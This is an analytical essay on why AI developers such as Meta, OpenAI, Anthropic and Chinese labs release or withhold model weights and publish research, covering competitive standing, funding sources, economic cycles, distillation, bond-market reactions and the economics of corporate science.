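Meta changed course on 10 August. It released Muse Glimmer, a small model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and promised the weights of Spark 1.2, then its best model on the market. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models needed to be the best in the world. Nolan suggests that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Test results from five days earlier support that reading. Spark 1.2 had scored 54, against 61 for Claude Opus 5 and 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

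Meta kept its promise even after its position improved. Spark 1.3 came out in September, and its strongest version trailed only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). In October Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on a revised index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms was the August model.

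Spark 1.2 was by then neither Meta's best model nor the best free one, so Meta gave up little by releasing it. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work, according to The Indian Express. By contrast, Meta's newer Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Opus 5.5, and Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Meta's coding product, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Spark 1.2 had cost $1.25 and $4.25.

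These decisions fit a looser version of the hypothesis, in which Meta withholds a model while it can sell it at a good price and releases it once free alternatives have caught up. Even this version doesn't explain why Meta kept Spark 1.1 closed in July. Meta may also have always meant to return to open releases. In April it said it hoped to open-source future versions of Spark, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports. *Open Weight Durability* allows for this possibility but doubts it.

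### How the other developers fit

Artificial Analysis has revised its index several times, so the scores in the table below are comparable only within a row. For example, Muse Spark's score was 52 in April but had become 43 by July.

| Date | Decision | Standing at about that time | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Meta opens Llama 4 | 18 and 13, far behind | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI opens gpt-oss | Behind the best Chinese open models and OpenAI's own closed ones | Partly |
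| April 2026 | Meta withholds Muse Spark | 52, fourth | No |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek opens V4 Pro | 52, leader 60 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Opus 4.7 | 57, leader 60 | No |
| Summer 2026 | Moonshot opens Kimi K3 | 57, third, leader 60 | Yes, narrowly |
| August 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Opus 5 | 61, first | Yes |
| August 2026 | Meta opens Muse Glimmer | 35, against 57 for its own Spark 1.2 | Partly |
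| October 2026 | Meta opens Spark 1.2 and withholds Muse Wonder | Wonder Full 56, leader 58 | Partly |
| October 2026 | Google withholds Gemini 4 Carbon | First | Yes |

Five of the ten decisions fit the pattern and two clearly don't, but most of the good fits are weak evidence because they come from companies that hardly ever change their policy. Anthropic withholds its weights whether it is first or slightly behind. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon closed when it was five points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon when it took first place at the end of October. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released their main models while behind, and we can only guess what they would do in first place.

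Kimi K3 fits the hypothesis less well than its row in the table suggests. It ranked third in July, three points behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Muse Spark ranked lower in April, yet Moonshot published K3's weights and Meta did not publish Spark's. The same article shows how quickly these rankings change. Six developers had a model scoring above 50 in July, compared with two in early June, and the top three models came from three different companies. Spark took nine months to develop, and a company that plans a release that far ahead can't know how its model will rank at launch.

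A developer's competitive standing may affect its licence terms more than its decision to release weights. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson observes that terms have tightened as open models have improved. Kimi K2.6's licence, for example, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek's terms, however, became more permissive. Alderson also counted Meta among the companies that had stopped releasing weights, but Meta resumed a few months later.

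Apart from Meta, OpenAI is the only company in the table that clearly changed its policy. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence. Artificial Analysis judged the larger one the most intelligent American open-weight model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was less capable than DeepSeek's updated R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which scored 59 and 64, and than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini.

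OpenAI was therefore behind in open models, and it released one that didn't threaten the products it sold. Bhattacharjee says alarm at China's progress prompted the release. That is plausible, and the timing of Altman's remark supports it, but it differs from the hypothesis because OpenAI was responding to competition for developers rather than to a fall in its overall rank.

What a company sells predicts these choices better than its rank does. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Bhattacharjee names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir among the signatories, all of which have large businesses other than selling their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. Neither did Google, which weakens the pattern because Google also has a large advertising and cloud business. Meta signed but fits the pattern poorly, because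 its newest open weights at the time, Llama 4's, were 15 months old.

### Small models open, flagship closed

Google, OpenAI and Meta each release the weights of their smaller models and sell access to their strongest ones. Google's open Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, scored 30 in August 2026. Glimmer, which is almost the same size, scored 35, and Spark 1.2 scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

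The arrangement costs so little because that gap is so large. A business that pays for Spark to carry out long coding tasks can't replace it with Glimmer. Glimmer suits other users, such as a student with a good laptop or a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines. Glimmer takes up about 60 gigabytes at full precision, but compressing it to half a byte per weight reduces that to 18, which fits on a powerful laptop. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a home graphics card. Many of these users would never have bought access to a flagship, and some will get used to the company's tools. Meta didn't offer Glimmer through its own API at launch, so it wasn't trying to earn much from it directly.

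The compromise makes it hard for a developer to decide how good its open model should be. A model that is too good competes with the paid one, but if it is too weak, other developers will choose someone else's. Glimmer scored slightly below Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.6 27B. It also had a much worse hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on a test of factual knowledge (82% against 49%). Alderson ranks Gemma and gpt-oss generally behind the Chinese open models. DeepSeek and Moonshot release models near the top of their range, which raises the standard a small free model has to meet.

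A developer can also separate the two products by time. Meta offered Spark 1.2 through its API about ten weeks before releasing the weights, and by then Spark 1.3 had replaced it as the company's best model. xAI did something similar with its older Grok models. The delay lets a developer sell a model while it is new and gain goodwill from it later, which works well when the next version is only a month or two away. Moonshot waited only 12 days to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it had far less time to sell the model without competition from other hosts. Alderson notes that Alibaba has offered some Qwen models first, or only, through its API.

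Meta says Spark Open reflects its wish to give everyone "access to the best models". That is hard to reconcile with its decision to withhold Muse Wonder, though Spark Open gave American developers a stronger domestic open model than they had before.

### Distillation

Distillation gives a leader another reason to withhold weights. To distill a strong model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill without its developer having to repeat the research. Companies often do this with their own models. Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, so Glimmer is a smaller, weaker model with some of the closed model's ability.

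Published weights make distillation much easier for a rival. The rival can run the model as often as it can afford to, and the developer can't cut off its access. It can also see the probability the model gives every possible next word, which is far more informative than the single word that appears in an answer. A leader has the most to lose from this, since rivals gain little from distilling a model that trails the best free ones.

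Withholding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because anyone who can buy API access can save the model's answers. A closed developer worried about copying has to take other steps, such as blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or choosing its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). Alderson adds that distillation still depends on a strong base model, so a developer can't use it to avoid all the cost of building one.

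In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through signs such as internet addresses and request metadata, but it did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to rely on its description.

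Logs of this kind can show what an account asked and, with some uncertainty, who was behind it, but not how much the answers improved the other company's model, which depends on how the company used them. Testing that would require the accused developers' training records, or an experiment that trained the same model with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic competes with all three companies, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. That is a reason to want the evidence made public, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

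## How do funding and the state of the economy affect release?

A developer pays for most of a model before anyone uses it, and must soon start paying for the next one, even if rivals have copied the last. In the first six months of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was about 55% of its revenue for the period, which was $16.3 billion according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Developers need funders to advance such sums, and what the funders want in return limits what the developers can give away.

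### Who pays, and what they expect back

The table sorts developers by their main source of money. Several have more than one.

| Source of money | What the payer expects, and when | Developers | What they release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising profit | Better AI in the company's own products, over several years | Meta, Google | Weights of small or older models |
| Chip profit | More demand for chips, fairly soon | Nvidia | Weights of main models, much of the data and method |
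| The founder's other business | Whatever the founder wants | DeepSeek, until its latest round | Weights of main models, detailed reports |
| Venture capital and other private investment | Shares that rise in value, to sell after some years | Mistral, Moonshot, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI | Anything from the flagship to small models only |
| Stock-market listing | Rising revenue and eventual profit, checked at every set of results | Z.ai, MiniMax, Anthropic | Weights from Z.ai and MiniMax, none from Anthropic |
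| Philanthropy | Research that others can use, with no repayment | Ai2 | Weights, data and code |
| Public money | A national model and skills, with no repayment | The Swiss consortium | Weights, data and code |

Ai2 and the Swiss consortium release the most because their funders don't need the money back. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up Ai2 in 2014 and paid for it. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built the Apertus model and, Mozilla notes, trained it on public supercomputers. But such funders have far less to spend. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised Ai2 $152 million for open scientific models, which would cover about three days of Anthropic's computing bill. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

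Venture investors make money by selling their shares in young companies, often when a company lists on the stock market or is taken over. Before then, popularity can raise the value of those shares even if the company makes no profit, so a free model can be worth its cost to investors. Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025, before it had released a frontier model. It promised to publish its models' weights but keep its data and training system private, and planned to earn money from large companies and governments. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. Its first product was a paid service for further training open-weight models, including Alibaba's and Meta's, so it could profit from openness without first paying to develop its own frontier model.

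Mistral shows how a company can become less open as it matures. It became known in 2023 for small models released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In September 2025 ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in the company. A year later Mistral restricted commercial use of its flagship model. Investors who have put in that much eventually want revenue, though there is no public evidence that they asked for the new licence.

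Companies that earn money from chips and cloud computing also finance closed models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%. Nvidia, which led the investment in Reflection AI, was also among the companies due to buy shares in Anthropic's private placement, a sale to chosen investors alongside the public offering.

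Among developers that rely on investors, the type of funding is a poor guide to whether they release weights. Anthropic and Moonshot both grew on private investment, but Anthropic withholds all its weights and Moonshot publishes those of its flagship model. Anthropic has much more revenue to protect. Khaleej Times reports that its sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October.

### OpenAI's change of 2019

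OpenAI was the first prominent developer with an open mission to need more money than donors would give. It started as a non-profit in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges from its backers. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents, and it released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1 (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). By OpenAI's own later account, it received only about $130 million in donations.

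In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Investors and employees could own part of it, but the first investors could receive no more than 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise so much while putting its mission first. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

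Critics objected that a cap of 100 times was hardly a limit. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, complained that OpenAI had become a closed, profit-first company effectively controlled by Microsoft. He sued in 2024, and OpenAI responded by publishing emails. In one from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from it. Musk agreed. Musk also wrote in late 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year.

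The emails weaken the claim that investors' money turned an open organisation into a closed one, because its leaders already expected to share less long before they took any. They don't explain why it closed when it did. Björkegren writes that some observers noted that the secrecy began just as the models became commercially useful.

OpenAI's need for capital explains its treatment of GPT-3 better than its treatment of GPT-2. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced the new company, citing the risk of misuse. It released that version in November, after Microsoft had invested. The lasting change came in June 2020, when OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid API. In explaining that choice, it first mentioned paying for its research, then the difficulty and cost of running such large models, and then the ease of stopping misuse. OpenAI had no advertising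 or chip business that a free GPT-3 could have helped, so it had to earn a return from the model itself.

OpenAI's limits on investors also ended in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI had released gpt-oss two months earlier, so even as it grew more dependent on investors, it could still release a model that did not affect its paid products.

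### Opposing predictions for a boom and a slump

When money is easy to raise, a startup can release a model at a loss, which investors cover in the hope that its users will become valuable later. An established company can fund a release from its profits. But a boom also makes secrets more valuable. If investors value a leading developer at $1.5 trillion, as they did Anthropic when it listed, a release that lowered the value by 1% would cost its owners $15 billion, which few gains in goodwill or recruitment could offset.

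A slump can force a company to charge for its models instead of releasing the weights, because it makes future gains worth less today. Jamison and Yu found that the benefits of openness seem to come mostly from later models. Suppose a release loses $80 million in sales now and brings in $100 million in two years. If investors want 5% a year, the later gain is worth about $91 million today and the release is profitable. If they want 18%, it is worth only $72 million, and the company does better by keeping the weights. Some AI companies face rates close to that. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, reached almost 18% in late November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

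The opposite prediction is that a slump pushes weak developers to open up. They have few sales to lose, and a popular release may be their best chance of attracting the next investor. Customers with tight budgets also look for cheaper models. (Recessions can make governments more protectionist too, which would affect release through the law.)

Each of these predictions can be true of some companies. In a boom, a developer with a valuable lead has more reason to protect it, while newcomers can afford to give models away. In a slump, each developer has to choose between charging its existing users and seeking new ones. So the state of the economy alone doesn't predict whether developers will be more or less open overall.

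### The record from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the US central bank raised interest rates rapidly, and the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell by a third. Meta lost nearly two thirds of its market value that year. In February 2023 it gave approved researchers access to the weights of Llama. The weights leaked within days, and in July Meta let anyone download Llama 2. This timing fits the idea that companies release more when their finances weaken, though Meta was still making large profits and could afford the release.

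Stability AI, a British startup, is a better example of how a shortage of money affects release. Releasing the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 brought in investors, and the company raised $101 million two months later. By the end of 2023 it was short of cash, which led it to begin charging companies for commercial use of its newest models. Investors were rushing into AI that year, so the shortage was specific to Stability AI.

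The boom that began in 2023 supports both predictions about easy money. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their flagship models closed throughout, and Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, while the boom was still under way. But Mistral raised large sums while publishing weights, and Björkegren cites research showing that open-weight models and the companies making them grew in number faster than their closed equivalents.

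Borrowing costs rose sharply in 2026. The US central bank raised rates for the first time since 2023, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). The European Central Bank found that AI spending had exceeded the cash that most of the largest American cloud companies earned from their operations, according to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). Companies that once paid for AI out of their profits increasingly borrow to fund it. The Nasdaq reached its record on 6 October and then fell, most steeply in the second half of November. It dropped 5.28% on 20 November, wiping out its gains for the year, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

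Anthropic listed its shares during this market decline. When it first filed for a listing, it said that the sale would depend on market conditions. Investors put its fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, but at $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after a bad day for the market on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Raising $80 billion means selling about 4% of the company at the higher value and 6.4% at $1.25 trillion.

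Anthropic still raised more than any company had in a previous listing. It sold 956 million shares itself at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the banks then bought another 147 million, as the company confirmed on 20 November. These sales raised about $92 billion for Anthropic before fees, and the private placement raised about $26 billion more. By 25 November the shares had traded as low as $73.85. The Standard reports that Anthropic has acknowledged it may need to borrow in future. The company has kept its weights closed both before and after listing.

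OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. Adevărul's *Lovitură pentru giganții AI* reports that its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, 20% below expectations. According to the article, OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and now plans to list in 2027. CFi.CN's *OpenAI增长失速拖累科技股 AI估值泡沫风险凸显* (2026) adds that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had lowered the prices of its cheaper models, but GPT-6.2 Astra remains closed. A developer having trouble raising money might release a strong model for attention, but OpenAI's $50 billion a year in sales gives it far more to lose from a release than a struggling startup has.

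The Chinese AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By late October, their combined market value was $150 billion below its peaks, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Z.ai had lost 81% of its value since June. MiniMax traded at seven and a half times its listing price in March but later fell below the listing price, a drop of at least 87%. Both companies were still losing money, and JPMorgan expected AI models and applications to become profitable only around 2028.

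Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares fell partly because of other companies' openness. Both dropped in September when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, and again when Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026). On 15 October each fell by more than 10%, 东方财富网's *港股大模型股下跌 智谱MINIMAX跌超10%* (2026) reports. Mint also mentions price cuts by American developers, possible listings by DeepSeek and Moonshot that would compete for investors' money, and a large block of shares that early investors could sell from January. Heavy use of open models hasn't brought in matching revenue. On the AI service of the software company Vercel, they had over 71% of tokens in September but about 23% of estimated spending, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

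The slump has not yet made the two companies visibly less open. On the day MiniMax's shares fell below their listing price, Chinese state media reported that it and DeepSeek had completed the official procedures for open-sourcing models and licensing them abroad, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). That shows an intention to keep releasing models, but a few weeks of low share prices is too short to change a model already in training.

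DeepSeek raised money more easily than its listed rivals. Its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund had paid for its early models, so it had no outside shareholders to satisfy. Its latest round brought in about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), twice its original target, from investors including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The company is spending more on data centres and open models, and is preparing to list. Investors were therefore willing to back an open developer, but a better test of whether outside capital reduces openness will come when they want their money back.

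Meta, Mistral and Moonshot also kept releasing large models between mid-October and early November, all with commercial limits. One would expect such limits from companies that need to earn more, but the slump can't explain all of them. Moonshot had attached conditions to Kimi K2.6 months before the slump, and Meta had promised in August to release the weights of Spark 1.2.

There have been very few cycles of boom and slump to learn from. The 2022 downturn was nearly over before ChatGPT turned language models into a large business. The boom that followed lasted almost four years, with brief falls along the way. The latest slump is two months old and may not last. Developers take months to train a model, so most of the releases it could influence have not happened yet.

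### Bond prices around open and closed releases

The economist Daniel Björkegren studied the reverse question of whether releases affect financial markets. An earlier study, by Andrews and Farboodi, had found that long-term US interest rates tended to fall around releases of leading models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added many more open ones. His sample has 47 releases from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral between late 2022 and 2025, and 23 of them are open-weight.

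His main measure is the yield on US government bonds, which is the annual return that a buyer gets at the current price. He also looked at company bonds, inflation-protected bonds, shares, the dollar and a measure of expected stock-market volatility. For each release he followed prices from 15 trading days before to 15 days after, using an equation of this form:

daily change in yield = effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + usual daily change + chance

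The total movement linked to each kind of release is the sum of separate effects for each of the 31 days around a release. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The effects roughly cancelled out when all the releases were pooled. Company bond yields moved in much the same way, and yields on inflation-protected bonds moved less.

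Open models in the sample were generally weaker than closed ones, and many came from Chinese developers, so Björkegren also split the releases by test score, by distance from the best model, by changes in forecasts of when general AI would arrive and, among the open models, by country. None of these splits explained the yields as consistently as whether the weights were open. The gap between open and closed releases was also more robust across his checks than the rise in yields after open releases, which was not clearly distinguishable from the usual trend in some of them.

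One possible explanation is that open models let many more companies invest in AI, so more of them borrow and interest rates rise. Investors might also expect faster growth from open models, or greater danger. Björkegren does not claim to know which explanation is right, and the bond prices are consistent with all of them. He found hints that the shares of large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

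The results also depend on the strong assumption that the timing of releases is unrelated to other news that moves interest rates. The 47 releases each have a 31-day window, for a total of 1,457 days, but the period had fewer than 800 trading days. The average trading day therefore falls within more than 1.8 windows, and the equation has to divide that day's change in yields between them. Yields also started to move about seven trading days before a release. Investors may have heard rumours, but unrelated events could produce the same pattern.

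Even if the estimates are right, they show only how bond investors reacted to releases, not whether higher interest rates make developers less willing to release. Testing that would require comparing decisions by similar companies with different borrowing costs. Adding the releases of autumn 2026 would enlarge the sample, but those releases came during rate rises, American elections and a leadership crisis at Nvidia, any of which could have moved bond prices far more than a new model.

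## Why would a company publish its research at all?

Corporate scientists typically publish their research, although companies protect their products with patents, copyright and secrecy. American businesses paid for about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, or 43% of the national total, according to *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020). A company that releases model weights can hope to earn more from its chips, cloud or advertising, but a research paper rarely helps to sell anything, and rivals can use it to reach the same result without paying for the failed attempts.

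Economists have several explanations for why companies publish research, but some explain only why a company does research, which it could keep secret.

### Research as the price of understanding others' work

In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990), the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies pay for basic research when its results are uncertain and hard to keep to themselves. He treated it as a very long-term investment, which suits established companies that can wait. Some of the discoveries were made by accident by people working on something more practical. He also argued, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, that taking part in a research community may be the best way to stay in touch with it.

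Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, developed the idea that companies need their own research to use other people's. Absorptive capacity is a company's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. It depends mostly on what the company's people already know. In simplified form, their model is:

technical knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × (what leaks from rivals + what universities and others publish)

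In this model, a company's absorptive capacity grows with its own research, so a company that does none gains little from others' research, however much they publish. Leaks from rivals therefore encourage a company to do research, because it needs its own researchers to make use of them. Leaks to rivals still discourage research, as economists had usually thought, because the rivals share the benefit.

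Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units of 318 American companies, using spending data from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of research managers. They expected companies to spend more on research where outside knowledge was harder to apply. Companies did spend more in industries where basic science was more relevant, but the relevance of applied science had no such effect. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, and Cohen and Levinthal attributed this to its rapid progress.

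Machine learning also moves fast, and its results build on each other. By their argument, companies need their own researchers most in such a field. But this is only a reason to employ researchers, who can read papers without writing any. Rosenberg's point about taking part gives a reason to publish. Researchers elsewhere are more likely to discuss unfinished work and failed experiments with someone who has something to offer in return.

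Exchanging research with outsiders is worth most when they know things the company doesn't. The theory that companies publish to gain from this exchange fits poorly with the history of American industry. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues find in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that corporate research emerged when the country's universities were behind the world frontier, so the early corporate laboratories can't have had much to learn from them.

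### Papers as signals

Diana Hicks, who studies science policy, argued in 1995 that a company's papers are evidence of knowledge it can't or won't write down, such as the skill of its staff. A good paper shows other scientists that the company is worth trading information with. Arora and colleagues cite her and others for the broader idea that a scientific reputation attracts investors, customers and regulators. Rosenberg noticed a similar effect in markets where the government is the only buyer and can't easily judge a supplier's competence.

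Arora and colleagues found that companies were worth less on the stock market when rivals drew on their science. This suggests that signalling is not the main purpose of publishing, since a company should then gain when competitors confirm the quality of its papers by building on them. However, the result is an average over listed manufacturers, most of which already had products that investors could judge. A young AI lab with no revenue may have little to show investors except its papers.

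Publishing to signal ability also requires much less disclosure than publishing to exchange knowledge. A lab can impress investors by announcing that its model solved a hard problem, but other researchers need to know how it was done. A technical report with many scores and little detail about methods therefore keeps most of the signal's value while revealing little else.

### Scientists who pay to publish

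Companies may also publish because their scientists want to. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, gave two reasons a company might let its researchers pursue and publish their own work, with opposite effects on pay. If scientists enjoy doing so, they should accept lower pay. If publishing instead gives the company earlier access to useful discoveries, the company should make more money and may share some of it with them.

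Comparing average salaries doesn't show whether scientists accept lower pay in order to publish, because companies that allow publishing may attract better scientists, who earn more anywhere. Suppose a strong biologist has an offer of $90,000 from a company that lets her publish and $110,000 from one that doesn't. A weaker biologist has one offer, of $60,000, from a company that forbids publishing. The offers that allow publishing average $90,000 and the others $85,000, so publishing seems to come with higher pay, even though the strong biologist would have to give up $20,000 to publish.

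Stern surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts and compared the job offers each had received. Companies that let their researchers do more science offered the same person lower pay. Economists who cite the study usually put the pay gap at around 20 to 25%. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person, and it came from one group of biologists choosing jobs early in their careers.

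Scientists vary widely around this average. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Other things being equal, those who valued papers mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more. A lab that bans publishing will therefore probably have to pay the most extra to the people it most wants to hire.

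### Publishing to block a patent

A company that doesn't want to patent a method can publish it to stop a rival from patenting it, since a patent office should refuse a patent on something already public. This keeps the method free for everyone, including the company. IBM ran a bulletin for such disclosures for decades.

A company may publish a method to stop rivals from patenting it. The document must describe the method well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but it does not have to be interesting or accepted by a journal. This reason applies only if the company expects rivals to patent the method and enforce the patent, which is less of a threat in AI than in many industries.

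### What rivals take

Arora and colleagues measured how much companies and their competitors use the research a company publishes. They followed 3,807 listed American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015 and matched about 800,000 scientific articles to the companies whose staff wrote them. Patents cite the earlier work they build on, including articles. The researchers counted a citation in a company's own patent as internal use, and gave citations in other companies' patents more weight the more closely the two companies' products competed.

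Among companies with at least one cited article, other companies' patents cited a company's science an average of 8.6 times a year, while its own patents cited it 3.9 times. Weighting the outside citations to count only the competitive part reduces the 8.6 to 3.1, so most outside use probably did the company little harm. But other companies also made more use of the articles that were useful to the company itself. An article cited by its owner's patents received 1.1 outside citations on average, compared with 0.1 for the rest.

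Companies published more research when their own patents had drawn on their earlier science, and less when rivals' patents had. Ideas from Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, for example, helped Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, but the laser printer was close to Xerox's main business and paid for the laboratory, at least for a time.

When a field becomes promising, a company publishes more about it, and its rivals patent more in it and cite the company's articles. Rivals' use of the research then appears to go with more publishing, which hides any harm from that use. Arora and colleagues needed something that made rivals patent more for reasons unrelated to the science, so they used state and federal tax credits for research. A credit makes research cheaper for the companies that get it without making the field more promising. They used the credits to predict how much each company's rivals would patent,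 then used that prediction to isolate the part of rivals' citations that was unrelated to how promising the field was.

With this correction, a 10% increase in rivals' citations was associated with about 1.4% fewer articles, nearly double the earlier estimate of 0.7%. Roughly 0.64 of an internal citation offset one citation from a rival.

Arora and colleagues don't claim that their estimates are causal. They did not apply the same correction to internal use. A subsidised rival is also a stronger competitor, which could lead a company to cut its research even if the rival never read its articles. Counting articles also can't show whether a company stopped doing research or only stopped publishing it. They interpret the decline mainly as less research, and national figures support this, with research falling from over 31% of corporate research and development in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. An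 AI lab, however, could easily publish less without doing less research.

Between 1980 and 2015, the number of articles companies published per dollar of sales fell by about 60%. Rivals' patents became about 350% more likely to cite a company's science, and the company's own patents became about 150% more likely to cite it. *The risk of research* (American Economic Association, 2021) notes that the two kinds of citation were equally common in 1990, but that citations by rivals were twice as likely by 2015. Arora and colleagues calculate that these changes could explain up to 40% of the fall in publishing, which looks too high. They seem to multiply 350% by their estimated elasticity of 0.146, a method that works for small changes but not for one this large. Compounded, a 4.5-fold rise in rivals' citations implies 4.5^−0.146, or about 20% fewer articles. Companies' greater use of their own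 science offsets some of this, leaving a net fall of about 13%, roughly a fifth of the actual decline. Rivals' use of published science probably explains part of the decline, but most of it needs another explanation.

### Why patents protect drugs better than AI methods

A drug company can publish the science behind a medicine because a patent on the molecule still stops others from selling it. Life sciences have the strongest patent protection, and Arora and colleagues report that corporate publishing fell least there. They suggest that harmful leaks may be rarest in that sector.

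AI methods are harder to protect with patents than drugs are. American courts reject patents on abstract ideas, and European law excludes mathematical methods as such, although a specific technical application can qualify in both places. A chemist can buy a rival's pill and analyse it, but a training method leaves little trace in a model's answers, so a patent owner may never learn that someone copied the method. Engineers can also often change a training method slightly and get much the same result, whereas a small change to a drug molecule can ruin the drug. Patents take years to obtain, and by then the method may be out of date.

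In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the Transformer, a design in which a model compares every word in a passage directly with the others instead of reading them in order. The paper built on attention, a technique that researchers in Montreal and Bremen had published in 2014, so Google had also gained from other people's openness. Google received a patent in 2019, by which time OpenAI had built its first GPT models on the Transformer. The main claim of that patent describes a system with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and GPT uses only the decoder. Google later obtained related patents, but nearly every developer of language models adopted the design anyway.

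"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, the design OpenAI later built on. Google could have delayed OpenAI by keeping it secret, but nobody can say by how much. Other groups were already working on attention and might have found something similar within a year or two, and all eight authors eventually left Google, taking what they knew with them. Google also used the design in its search engine and later in Gemini, which offset some of the business it may have lost by publishing.

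### What this predicts for an AI lab

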